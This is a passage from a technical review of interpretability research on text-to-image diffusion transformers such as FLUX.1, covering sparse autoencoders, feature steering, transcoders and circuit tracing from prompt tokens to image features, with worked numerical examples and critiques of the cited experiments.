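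The readings also do not always agree with the images. In a smaller set of 85 pairs, suppression in steps 1–10 left the fewest lasting warnings on two-object prompts, but suppression in all 40 steps rescued more images (69.2%, compared with 42.3%).

Removing the path entirely could be a mistake, because the template tokens, which Li and colleagues credit with maintaining an object's identity, receive information from the image through it. Yang and colleagues never remove it entirely, and the iSFG setting in their timing test keeps 80% of each message.

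### Why a working remedy doesn't prove its diagnosis

Prompt reinjection could work even if nothing had been forgotten. Suppose a text state is the sum of a part $P$ from the prompt and a part $I$ from the image. Reinjection increases $P$, and feedback suppression reduces $I$. Since

$$1.25\,P + I = 1.25\,(P + 0.8\,I)$$

a quarter more prompt and a fifth less image give vectors that differ only in length, and after layer normalisation they are the same to the image tokens. Real reinjection and real suppression aren't this tidy, but the example shows why a better image can't settle whether the prompt was too weak or the feedback too strong. Nor does the higher score of SFG make its diagnosis more likely, because SFG also strengthens the text-to-image path and pays for extra predictions.

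Comparing runs of the same prompt is more informative. Training and text encoding are the same across these runs, so forgetting that depends only on depth can't explain why one starting noise leads to an orange and another doesn't. Such forgetting could still make the model more prone to omissions in general. To explain individual failures, Yao and colleagues would have to show that "orange" fades more in the failed runs, but their probes don't separate failures from successes.

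Feedback, by contrast, can explain why a picture with only an apple stays that way, but not why the apple appears first. The image tokens are pure noise at the first step, so something in that noise must favour one fruit before feedback can preserve it, and none of the three accounts explains what it is.

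## Sparse features in the text pathway

Prompt reinjection and feedback suppression change whole text states, and the omission probe reads one direction chosen in advance. Finding out which concepts a vector contains without choosing them beforehand requires splitting the vector into parts. Its individual numbers, or neurons, rarely match concepts, because a network has to represent far more concepts than the 3,072 numbers in a FLUX.1 token. Since any one image contains only a few of these concepts, the network can give each concept its own direction and let the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated concepts.

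### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. It is a small network that learns from stored activations, while the image model stays frozen, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, write the encoder and decoder as

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

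The encoder computes how active each feature is, keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active ones. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$, often with an extra term to revive "dead" features that never become active. Other SAEs have no fixed $k$ and penalise activity instead:

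$$\mathcal L = \|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

For a small example, take activations of two numbers and a dictionary of three features: "white" with the direction $(1, 0)$, "sign" with $(0.6, 0.8)$ and "sky" with $(-0.8, -0.6)$. An activation with "white" at strength 2 and "sign" at strength 1 is

$$2\,(1,0) + 1\,(0.6,0.8) = (2.6,\ 0.8)$$

Suppose the encoder's rows are $(1,-0.75)$, $(0,1.25)$ and $(-0.8,-0.6)$, and all biases are zero. The encoder's values before the ReLU are $2.6-0.6=2$, $1$ and $-2.56$, and the ReLU changes the last to 0. The SAE therefore recovers both concepts at the right strengths. The first neuron's value alone would not be enough to do this, since it would also be 2.6 for "white" at strength 2.6 with no sign.

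However, nothing in the training objective refers to concepts. If white signs were common in the data, a single "white sign" feature along $(2.6, 0.8)$ could reconstruct the same activation with a strength of 2.72, giving a smaller sparsity penalty than two features with a total strength of 3. Sparsity thus favours merging concepts that often occur together, such as "red" and "stop sign". El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, list merging among the known weaknesses of SAEs. They also mention the opposite problem of one concept split over several features, a bias towards frequent patterns, and unstable features in large SAEs.

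### Features of the text encoding

An SAE trained on the text encoder describes what the prompt says. Kim and Ghadiyaram chose this site partly because many image models share a few text encoders, so one SAE can serve several of them. For FLUX.1-dev, they trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 23 of T5, using prompts from I2P, a collection for testing whether models produce inappropriate images. To steer, they encode a short text $C$ that names the concept, such as "violence, blood", and add its decoded features to the prompt:

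$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + W_{\text{dec}}(\lambda\, z_C)$$

A negative $\lambda$ weakens the concept and a positive one strengthens it. The formula adds every feature that the concept text activates, rather than steering by single features. Kim and Ghadiyaram switch off the top-$k$ rule for this step, so weakly active features contribute too. If the SAE reconstructed the concept text perfectly, the formula would add that text's own encoding, minus the bias, and the SAE would be unnecessary. Their main comparison doesn't include this simpler edit.

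The measured results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Steering reduced the share of I2P images with nudity from 17.8% to 0.36%. In a study with 22 participants and 50 harmless images, participants favoured the steered version in 44.7% of choices and the original in 44.9%, so steering apparently did little damage to ordinary pictures. Enlarging the dictionary from 3,072 features to 49,152 brought no improvement, as expected if steering depends on the concept's whole code rather than on a few well-separated features. For FLUX.1-dev, the evidence is a set of example images.

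Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *SAEdit*, select features more narrowly. Their SAE also has 65,536 features, about 300 of them active per token, and learned from the final T5 encodings of 12 million prompts and captions (about 800 million tokens, without padding). For an edit such as "happy", GPT-5 wrote 100 pairs of prompts like "man on the beach" and "happy man on the beach". In each pair, the method keeps the features whose highest activation over the tokens rises by the largest factor. The main direction that the 100 results have in common becomes the edit direction $d$, and the method adds it to one token's encoding $e$:

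$$e' = S_{\text{dec}}\big(S_{\text{enc}}(e) + \omega\, d\big)$$

If the edited token is "woman", the woman in the picture laughs and the child next to her does not. The noise and the other token encodings stay the same, so this is evidence of influence as well as representation. It also shows that a single noun's encoding can carry an attribute to the right person. Kamenetsky and colleagues state that $\omega=0$ returns the original encoding, but it returns the SAE's reconstruction of that encoding. An image generated with $\omega=0$ would therefore be the right baseline for separating the edit's effect from the reconstruction error's.

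The same directions worked in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which both use T5. In 390 pairwise judgments of FLUX images, participants preferred *SAEdit* overall to four other methods in 70–93% of cases. Kamenetsky and colleagues also show two examples where interpolating between T5 encodings without an SAE changed too little or altered the wrong things. Two examples are limited evidence, but *Concept Steerers* doesn't include this comparison.

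Some edits failed. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green made it look like a cartoon. Kamenetsky and colleagues suggest that the SAE can't separate concepts that the image model itself entangles. But the edit may have added only a beard to the text encoding, and the transformer may have drawn a man because its training data contains few bearded women. Checking whether the edit also activated features for "man" in the text encoding would help distinguish these explanations.

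El Harzli and colleagues avoid the search for meaningful features by defining them in advance. They generated about 1,500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 from a list of attributes, such as hair colour, pose and the object a person holds, so they know which concepts each prompt contains. Every concept has ten trainable numbers, which are zero in prompts without that concept. With the prompt encodings in $X$ and these numbers in $Y$, training minimises

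$$\mathcal L = \|X - W\,\sigma(Y)\|$$

where $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU. The list already determines which entries are zero, so the method needs no sparsity penalty and no encoder.

The ten dimensions contribute less than they seem to. A concept has the same ten numbers $y_k$ in every prompt that contains it, so its contribution is always the same vector $u_k = W_k\,\sigma(y_k)$, and the reconstruction is

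$$\hat x = \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{prompt}} u_k$$

El Harzli and colleagues propose using more dimensions per concept to separate concepts more finely. In this version, each concept's ten numbers are the same for every prompt, so one dimension per concept could represent exactly the same thing. The extra dimensions would help if an encoder set the numbers separately for each prompt. The paper describes such an encoder but doesn't train it.

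Each $u_k$ also covers the entire prompt encoding, about 1.3 million numbers, rather than a single token. It therefore depends on word positions and may not transfer to prompts with a different structure. In the experiment, El Harzli and colleagues inspected more than 50 images, and swapping dark hair for blond changed the hair colour in all of them, including those with combinations absent from the training set. They caution that hair colour may be an easy case and that other parts of the image sometimes changed too. They give no figure for reconstruction quality.

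A feature in the text encoding may also never affect an image. T5 learned its representations from text alone, and some of them, such as grammatical distinctions, may be useless to an image generator. The successful edits show that the transformer responds to certain directions, but not that it uses every feature active on a prompt.

### Features inside FLUX.1

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, make a similar objection to *Concept Steerers*. They argue that an SAE on the text encoder is less likely to reveal the concepts that the image transformer uses, and they trained theirs on image tokens inside FLUX.1[schnell]. The training images were 256 × 256 pixels and took a single denoising step. Each SAE saw 30 million tokens, as many as about 117,000 such images contain. The main site was block 18, the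 last double-stream block. (The text states suddenly become much longer there, which fits its suspected role in preparing for the single-stream blocks.)

At first, more than 99% of the features were dead. A few dozen directions contained most of the variance in the activations, so the SAE could explain over 60% of that variance with fewer than 1,000 features. Suppose one direction has a standard deviation of 100 and another has a standard deviation of 1. A 10% error in the first adds about 100 to the squared error, while ignoring the second adds only 1. Training therefore puts little pressure on the SAE to learn the second direction, even if it separates a white sign from a red one.

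Shabalin and colleagues solved this by whitening the activations, which means rotating them onto their principal components with a matrix $R$ and then standardising each component:

$$\tilde x = \frac{R\,x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

With whitening, fewer than 30% of the features were dead. Standardising without the rotation worked about as well. A drawback of whitening is that the loss gives equal weight to directions that the model may ignore. Between 10% and 50% of the variance typically remains unexplained, depending on the settings. Mazur and colleagues report that transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, offer a comparable trade-off between sparsity and faithfulness on the same model.

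A dictionary can explain most of the variance and still not be useful. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on image tokens in SANA and PixArt models, which are not MM-DiTs. One SAE explained 99.97% of the variance but used only 1.5% of its features. Subtracting the mean activation before training generally increased the number of features used.

### Labelling features

Shabalin and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a multimodal model from Google, to interpret the features in their SAE's dictionary of 64,000, of which 64 are active per token. They gave the model the images that activated each feature most strongly, with the active regions painted blue, and had it describe what the images had in common. They then had it check whether the description fitted individual images. SAE features generally scored higher than the neurons in FLUX.1's MLPs, but a few neurons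 that responded to contiguous regions with a fixed meaning scored extremely well.

Labels based on the images that activate a feature most strongly can be too narrow. A feature whose strongest images all show top hats may also respond more weakly to helmets and hair, which a test on only the strongest images would miss. Showing the judge images with medium and zero activation would test whether the label covers everything the feature responds to and nothing else.

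The comparison with neurons is a useful control, but the labels could still describe only simple properties such as colour, which Shabalin and colleagues acknowledge their pipeline may pick up. They cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who report that SAEs can find interpretable features even in randomly initialised transformers. Running the same labelling on FLUX.1 with random weights would show how much of the score depends on what the model has learned.

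Dictionaries with similarly high scores can also contain different kinds of feature. Shabalin and colleagues tested a second method, ITDA, which builds its dictionary from stored activations instead of learned directions. It scored about as well as the SAEs, but its features mostly described colours, textures and regions, while SAE features more often described objects such as hats and faces.

### Denoising time and lost prompt information

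Shabalin and colleagues trained only on the step from pure noise, but activations change as the image forms. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, let the SAE adjust to the denoising time $t$ before encoding:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1+\mathrm{scale}(t)) + \mathrm{shift}(t)$$

A small network computes the scale and shift, starting from the image model's own adaptive layer normalisation. Most of the work uses PixArt-α, with 80,000 captioned images for training and up to 73,728 features. The default setting is 5% sparsity. If that means 5% of the dictionary, about 3,700 features would be active at once in the largest dictionary, compared with 64 in the SAEs that Shabalin and colleagues labelled. Having so many active features would make accurate reconstruction easier, but each feature would explain less.

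On 500 held-out pairs, training on a random sixteenth of the tokens raised the average cosine similarity between original and reconstruction from 0.935 to 0.962. Adding the time adjustment raised it only to 0.964 but also cut the squared error by about a fifth. As evidence that the features have meaning, Huang and colleagues present some that respond to shadows, near and far objects, Rococo buildings and birds' beaks. They found these features by collecting 1,000 images of each target, so the examples show that the activations represent such concepts, but not how many of the 73,728 features have a clear meaning.

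They also replaced the original activations in FLUX-dev with reconstructions and then generated images. FID measures how much the generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. The other columns are scores on T2I-CompBench, where higher is better.

| FLUX-dev | FID | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Non-spatial | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original activations | 10.09 | 0.612 | 0.583 | 0.480 | 0.208 | 0.287 | 0.401 |
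| ordinary SAE | 10.18 | 0.489 | 0.441 | 0.432 | 0.178 | 0.216 | 0.314 |
| *TIDE* | 10.13 | 0.549 | 0.505 | 0.453 | 0.192 | 0.247 | 0.356 |

All six alignment scores fall, by 6–14% with *TIDE* and 10–25% with the ordinary SAE, although Huang and colleagues write that the scores stay close to the baseline or slightly improve. FID hardly changes, so the images remain about as realistic, but they match their prompts less well. The missing part $x-\hat x$ must therefore contain some of the prompt's influence, which someone who studies only the features would overlook. A concept such as "white" could be absent from the dictionary and still affect the image through the reconstruction error.

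### Steering with one feature

Edits that decode a changed set of features, as in *SAEdit*, lose whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Shabalin and colleagues avoid this by adding a feature's direction to the original activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

Steering is applied only in a chosen area of the image. Its effect usually matched the examples that activate the feature most strongly, but it depended on the prompt. An anime feature changed the image for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting features could remove only small details. Steering in all seven denoising steps caused visible artefacts, so the examples use only the first five. Strong or repeated additions can produce activations that did not occur in the network's training, and the SAE was trained only on the first of these steps.

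Xu and colleagues tested single features more systematically, on 1,000 edits in SANA and PixArt models. To choose a feature for "red dress", they subtracted the text embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" and chose the feature whose embedding was closest to the result. Each feature's embedding is an average over the 64 image patches that activate it most. With the best dictionaries, one feature achieved 78–86% of the gain from a dense direction, which they computed by comparing activations with those of an image generated from the target prompt. They chose the steering strength for each edit to maximise the measured gain, so some of the gain may come from that selection. Random features tuned in the same way would provide a baseline.

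They also scale each addition to the typical length of activations at that block and denoising step. This limits how far steering can push the network, but an activation of reasonable length can still be a combination the network has never produced. In one example, doubling the strength did not improve the edit to the dress any further and nearly doubled the change outside it. Xu and colleagues plausibly suggest that such side effects occur because they select a feature by what activates it, while the edit depends on how the feature's direction affects later layers.

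None of these studies compares text-stream features with image-stream features. Shabalin and colleagues expect the two streams to share some features and suggest measuring the cosine similarity between SAEs trained on each. This could miss matches in double-stream blocks, where separate weights allow the same concept to have a different direction in each stream. Comparing activations across many prompts would avoid the problem, since a text feature for "hat" should be active when the image feature for hats is. Removing the text feature and checking whether the image feature disappears would test whether the text feature causes the image feature.

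## Tracing circuits from prompt tokens to image features

Circuit tracing estimates how much each feature contributes to later ones, across blocks and between text and image tokens. For example, it can estimate how much a text feature for "stop sign" contributes to an image feature for red regions, which a dictionary of features doesn't show. *DifFRACT* (Mazur et al., June 2026) adapted the method to MM-DiTs, and an October revision added blind evaluations and two more models. Most of the paper's experiments use FLUX.1[schnell] with four denoising steps.

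### Transcoders

An SAE rewrites the activations at one point in the network. To reach a feature in a later block, information from that point has to pass through MLPs, whose nonlinearity makes the effect of one feature depend on which others are active. A transcoder gets around this by imitating the MLP itself. It reads the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the output as a sum of sparse features:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i z_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

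$z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is the direction that the feature adds to the output. The encoder adjusts the input to the denoising time, as in *TIDE*, and then computes the activations with a ReLU, as in an SAE. Training minimises the prediction error relative to the variance of the MLP's output, plus the usual sparsity penalty.

The method comes from research on language models. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a variant of transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show the features active on one prompt and how they contribute to one another. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended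 transcoder tracing to models that take images and text as input.

For FLUX.1, Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders with 49,152 features each, one for text tokens and one for image tokens in each of blocks 0–15. The image transcoders leave 4–30% of the variance unexplained and the text transcoders only 0.1–1.1%. The low figure for text mostly reflects padding tokens, which make up most of the text vectors in the training data. When the transcoders replaced all 32 MLPs at once, the final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals. The new images kept the composition but differed in textures and small objects.

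### From features to signed contributions

To study one target feature at one patch, Mazur and colleagues run the original model once on a prompt and record its activations at one denoising step. They then freeze the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation at their recorded values, so attention becomes a fixed weighted sum of value vectors. They also replace the MLPs with transcoders and add back the recorded transcoder errors as constants, so the frozen model matches the original's output on this prompt, apart from rounding.

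Everything between an earlier feature's output and the target is now linear. The target's input before its ReLU, $h$, is therefore a sum of signed contributions:

$$h = b + \sum_{\text{features}} A_i + \sum_{\text{inputs}} A_j + \sum_{\text{errors}} A_k$$

The inputs are the text encoding and the noisy image patches that enter the first block. The constant $b$ collects biases and other terms that don't depend on any of these sources. A feature's contribution is

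$$A_i = z_i\,\big(r \odot g\big)^{\top} d_i$$

where $g$ is the gate that the block applies to its MLP output, and $r$ is the gradient of $h$ with respect to the token's vector just after that block. For an error, the transcoder's error vector replaces $z_i d_i$. A text or image input contributes the dot product of its vector with the gradient at the entrance to the first block.

A single backward pass from the target gives the gradients for every token and block. Since text and image tokens share an attention operation, gradients pass between them, and the same formula covers contributions from text to image and from image to text.

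### A white stop sign as a sum

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the target is an image feature for red regions, at a patch where the stop sign will appear. One source is a text feature that is active on "stop sign" with a strength of 4. With two numbers per vector, let its direction be $(0.6, 0.8)$, the gate $(0.5, 1)$ and the gradient $(2, 1)$. Its contribution is

$$4 \times (2\cdot 0.5\cdot 0.6 + 1\cdot 1\cdot 0.8) = 4 \times 1.4 = 5.6$$

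The full sum might look like this:

| Source | Contribution to the red feature |
|---|---|
| text feature active on "stop sign" | +5.6 |
| text feature active on "white" | −3.6 |
| image feature from an earlier block | +0.8 |
| text encoding, directly | +0.6 |
| noisy image patches, directly | −0.2 |
| transcoder errors | +0.9 |
| constant | −1.5 |
| **total** | **+2.6** |

The total is positive, so the red feature stays active despite "white". Removing the contribution from "stop sign" would lower the total to −3.0, and doubling the contribution from "white" would lower it to −1.0. Either change would switch the red feature off, provided the attention weights and the other features stayed the same.

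The real graphs have this structure. For a red feature in block 10, Mazur and colleagues found positive contributions from text features active on the words for the object, and negative contributions from features for the requested colour. Red can therefore reach the picture through tokens for words other than "red". This doesn't establish whether the association between stop signs and red comes from T5 or from the transformer.

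### Building and pruning the graph

Every source has sources of its own, and following all of them would take far too many backward passes. Mazur and colleagues limit the search to 1,000 passes and choose greedily where to spend them:

1. Run a backward pass from the target and keep each contribution of at least 0.001 in absolute value.
2. Score every feature $v$ found but not yet traced by $\sigma(v)=\sum_u |A_{v\to u}|\,\mathrm{reach}(u)$, where $u$ runs over the features already traced.
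3. Trace the 50 features with the highest scores, update the scores, and repeat until the budget runs out.
4. Combine the contributions of the features that remain untraced into error nodes.

The reach of a feature is its influence on the target along all paths. To compute it, the method divides the absolute contributions into each feature by their total, which gives a matrix $N$, and adds up paths of every length:

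$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

The reach of $u$ is the entry of $B$ from $u$ to the target, and the target has a reach of 1. Taking absolute values keeps a strong inhibitor such as "white" near the top of the ranking, but $B$ then doesn't show whether a path raises or lowers the target.

The graph so far has a separate node for each feature at each position. The method merges each feature's nodes by summing its contributions over all positions, which can hide a feature that helps the target at one patch and hinders it at another. Pruning then keeps the smallest set of nodes that accounts for 80% of the influence within each stream, and the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. For image targets, the median graph shrinks from 10,356 nodes to 900 after merging and 310 after pruning, with about 16,000 edges. Mazur and colleagues group related features into "supernodes"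 before forming a hypothesis about such a graph.

### How much a graph accounts for

The sum is exact only before the search drops small contributions. Mazur and colleagues measured what the final graphs contain for 86 targets, as average shares of the target's input without the constant:

| Source | Image targets | Text targets |
|---|---|---|
| features | 46.1% | 84.1% |
| error nodes | 30.1% | 3.5% |
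| text encoding and noisy patches | 11.9% | 5.9% |
| dropped as too small | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| dropped by pruning | 4.4% | 5.8% |

Named features thus account for less than half of the input to a typical image target. The error nodes combine what the transcoders failed to reproduce with features that the search didn't trace, so better transcoders alone might not remove them. The shares also cover only the last step of a path. Each earlier image feature has its own error terms, so a long path from a word to a patch is less certain than a single contribution.

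A complete sum could still describe the wrong mechanism, because the frozen model might reach the same output in a different way from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore recommend checking graphs by intervening on the original model. Mazur and colleagues removed each graph's 30 most influential features one at a time, at a single position, and measured how much the inputs of the other 29 changed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets. Ameisen and colleagues had found 0.72 in a similar test on a language model.

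This is good evidence that the connections in the graphs exist in FLUX.1. It is weaker evidence for a claim such as "white lowers red", because the test compares only the sizes of the effects, not their signs.

### Text at the start, image at the end

To see how the sources change during generation, Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image targets at each of the four steps. Text supplied 89.9% of the attribution at the first step and 5.4% at the last. The share of edges that connect text and image features fell from 14.9% to 2.0%. They repeated the analysis on FLUX.1[dev] and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at matching noise levels, where 1 is pure noise:

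| Noise level | Image share, FLUX.1[schnell] | FLUX.1[dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 22.1% | 8.5% |
| 0.75 | 71.4% | 80.4% | 31.0% |
| 0.5 | 88.9% | 89.2% | 43.8% |
| 0.25 | 94.6% | 93.9% | 63.9% |

The pattern also appears in FLUX.1[dev], which takes 50 steps, so it isn't a by-product of generating an image in four. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium shows a similar shift but relies on text for longer. At the lowest noise level, 17.2% of its attribution still comes directly from the text encoding, compared with about 1% in both FLUX models.

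Some shift like this is almost unavoidable because, from the second step on, the prompt's earlier effects on the latent count as image contributions in the graph. So a text share of 5.4% at the last step doesn't mean the prompt determined only 5.4% of the picture's content.

Mazur and colleagues tested whether the text still matters late in generation by suppressing the text features for "cat" in either the first two steps or the last two. They used 12 prompts for a cat, with three noise samples each. Early suppression removed the cat from 72.2% of the 36 images, and late suppression removed it from none.

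To suppress a feature, Mazur and colleagues multiplied its activation by a factor $\alpha$ at every position. A factor of 0 would remove the feature, but they used −30, which reverses the feature's direction and gives it 30 times its normal strength. The early result therefore shows that these features can control whether a cat appears, but not that the cat depends on their normal activity. The late result is more informative because even this strong an intervention changed nothing, although multiplying the features would do little if they are barely active in late steps. The timing also agrees with the omission experiments by Baek and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, where early interventions worked best.

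### Concept features and context features

The graph for the prompt "a baseball bat on a table" contains text features that respond to "baseball bat", which Mazur and colleagues call concept features, and others that respond to related words such as "batter" and "glove", which they call context features. They suppressed each group at a factor of −15 on 16 prompts with three noise samples, and three annotators judged the images without knowing which group had been suppressed.

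Suppressing the context features left a bat-shaped object that no longer looked like a baseball bat, often a plain wooden stick, in 87.5% of images, and replaced or removed the object in 6.3%. Suppressing the concept features had the first effect in 27.1% of images and the second in 45.8%. Suppressing both groups left a recognisable bat in 2.1%. The graph therefore separates two sets of features with different effects, and a search for features labelled "baseball bat" would have found only one of them.

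The measured size of the context effect depends on how closely a stick-like object must resemble a baseball bat to count as one. The effect was 37.5% when Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a vision-language model, labelled the same images. The model labelled 53 of the 114 stick-like objects that the annotators no longer recognised as baseball bats as clear bats. Under its labels, the effect was still more frequent for context features than for concept features.

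Mazur and colleagues selected context features that are not active on the concept's own tokens. Multiplying an inactive feature has no effect, so these features must be active elsewhere in the text sequence, perhaps on "table" or in the padding. If so, this is another case of a concept being represented partly outside its own tokens.

### A feature that seems to hold back cats

The graph for a cat feature in image block 12 contains a text feature that is most active on the word "dog" and has many negative connections to cat features. Mazur and colleagues call it a dog-suppressor, although what it would suppress is the cat. They tested it on 12 prompts with three noise samples each:

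| Intervention on dog prompts | Cat appears |
|---|---|
| suppress the dog features | 2.8% |
| suppress the dog-suppressor | 0% |
| suppress both | 36.1% |

The combination has an effect that neither intervention has alone, even though it used weaker factors (−20 for the dog features and −30 for the suppressor, compared with −60 in the separate tests). But it is much less reliable than it seemed in the first version of the paper, which reported a cat on all tested noise samples.

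The inhibition interpretation needs a further test. If a feature contributes −2 to a cat feature, multiplying its activation by −30 changes that contribution to +60. The intervention may therefore produce a cat by adding a large positive input to the cat feature, rather than by removing inhibition from "dog". Setting the suppressor to zero while suppressing the dog features would help distinguish these explanations.

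### Overcoming a colour prior

FLUX.1 often draws a red sign for "a white stop sign", and it tends to make black ladybugs and blue pomegranates red too. If the signed sum is right, suppressing only the red image feature should help less than suppressing it along with the text features that feed it. But suppressing more features might work better no matter which ones they are.

Mazur and colleagues controlled for this by suppressing the red feature and three companion features for every method, at a factor of −80 at every step, for eight prompts with 30 noise samples each. One method took the companions from the attribution graph. Another, co-activation, chose features that were active together with the red feature across 48 prompts. Of two simpler methods, one chose features that were active on the prompt's own words, and the other chose features that differed from a neutral prompt.

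The object had the requested colour in 36.2% of images without intervention, 82.1% with the graph's companions and 76.7% with those from co-activation. The difference between the two sets of companions was not statistically significant. The graph's companions destroyed fewer objects, 13.8% compared with 21.7%. These figures come from one annotator's labels. In Qwen's labels, the gap in destroyed objects shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 and was no longer significant. Co-activation takes little compute, since it is only a correlation across 48 prompts, and on FLUX.1[schnell] its companions fix the colour about as well as the graph's do.

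The results for the other two models are better evidence for tracing. The table covers only noise samples for which Qwen judged the original object to be red. Each cell gives the percentage of objects that had the requested colour, then the percentage that were destroyed.

| Features suppressed | FLUX.1[schnell] | FLUX.1[dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| red feature only | 21.6 / 0.0 | 19.3 / 2.4 | 22.2 / 0.0 |
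| with companions active on the prompt | 52.3 / 0.0 | 19.3 / 42.2 | 36.4 / 1.0 |
| with companions from a neutral contrast | 17.1 / 82.0 | 22.9 / 77.1 | 24.2 / 63.6 |
| with companions from co-activation | 72.1 / 18.0 | 62.7 / 31.3 | 41.4 / 57.6 |
| with companions from the graph | 79.3 / 13.5 | 81.9 / 7.2 | 65.7 / 33.3 |

On both new models, the graph's companions produce the right colour more often than any other set, and they destroy fewer objects than companions chosen by co-activation. But they still destroy a third of the objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. That model's graphs also predict the effects of single removals less well, with a median correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.64 for FLUX.1[dev]. The comparison uses only five to seven prompts per model, because the others contributed no images with a red original.

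Multiplying by −80 also makes this more a test of whether the features can control the image than of whether they normally cause what appears in it. In the worked example, setting the "stop sign" feature to zero would be enough to switch red off. Multiplying it by −80 would change its contribution from +5.6 to −448, far outside the model's normal range. Such a large change probably destroyed some of the objects. Comparing the methods at several strengths would show whether the graph still does better when each method uses the factor that suits it.

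The useful range of intervention strengths can be narrow. Mazur and colleagues amplified text features for "right" and suppressed those for "left" on prompts that placed a red object on the left. At a strength of 3, almost nothing changed. At 10, the red object moved to the right half in 85% of images. A strength of 30 degraded 59 of 80 images beyond recognition.

### Where tracing finds a feature but no control

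Some graphs contain a plausible feature that has little effect. For "a room without a cat", Mazur and colleagues found text features for emptiness that are active on "without". When they amplified these features, the cat was absent from only 12.5% of 80 images, compared with 8.75% without intervention. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed it from all 80. They attribute the weak effect of the emptiness features to the transfer from text to image. But a feature that is active on "without" may represent emptiness in general rather than the absence of the cat, so the text states could also be part of the problem.

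Generating a bicycle with square wheels was even harder. Suppressing roundness features in the text had no effect. Amplifying features for angular shapes in the image tokens added square outlines around the wheels, but the wheels stayed round.

Amplifying the text features for larger numbers produced more objects, but not the number named. Without amplification, prompts that asked for five objects produced 5.31 on average. Amplifying the features for "three" changed the average to 4.33, "four" to 5.49, "five" to 6.44 and "seven" to 8.05. Amplifying "five" even moved the average further from five. The features may represent "more" or "fewer" rather than an exact number.

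Colour leakage, where one object's colour spreads to another, was only partly traceable. The graph for the blue cup in "a red apple and a blue cup" contains weak contributions from red text features. On 16 prompts of this type, amplifying such features turned the blue object red in 25% of images and the surroundings red in 62.5%. Amplifying the features can therefore cause leakage, but the experiment does not show that their much weaker normal activity does.

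### What stays outside the graph

With the attention weights frozen, the graph doesn't show why a patch attends to a word. If "stop" made the sign's patches attend more to "sign", the graph would attribute the resulting information to "sign" and might show no influence from "stop". Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happened in a language model that formed an acronym from "National Digital Analytics Group". "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suggest that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends.

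The pooled CLIP vector also has no node of its own, because the frozen model treats the scales, shifts and gates that depend on it as constants. If the pooled vector encodes "white", its effect on the red feature is included in the constant $b$ and in the weights of other contributions.

The graphs also trace features only in blocks 0–15, leaving out blocks 16–18 and all 38 single-stream blocks that follow. A graph can explain why a red feature became active in block 10, but not what those later blocks do with it. The interventions are needed as well because their effects pass through the later blocks, though they don't reveal the mechanism there.

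The choice of examples limits how far the successes generalise. Mazur and colleagues found their case studies through an exploratory search of roughly 2,000 features and about 150 graphs. The 86 graphs in their accuracy tests come from those case studies, not from an independent sample. Blind labelling guards against generous judgments of the images, but not against the selection of promising targets. Tracing and testing a random sample of image features by a fixed procedure would show how often tracing leads to a working intervention.

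Building such a sample would be slow but feasible. A graph takes a median of 40 minutes on an Nvidia H100 processor, including its accuracy test, so 100 graphs would take about 67 hours. Training transcoders for a new model would add about ten hours for each group of six. The attention weights and active features are specific to one prompt, noise sample and denoising step, so changing "white" to "blue" in the prompt requires a new graph.
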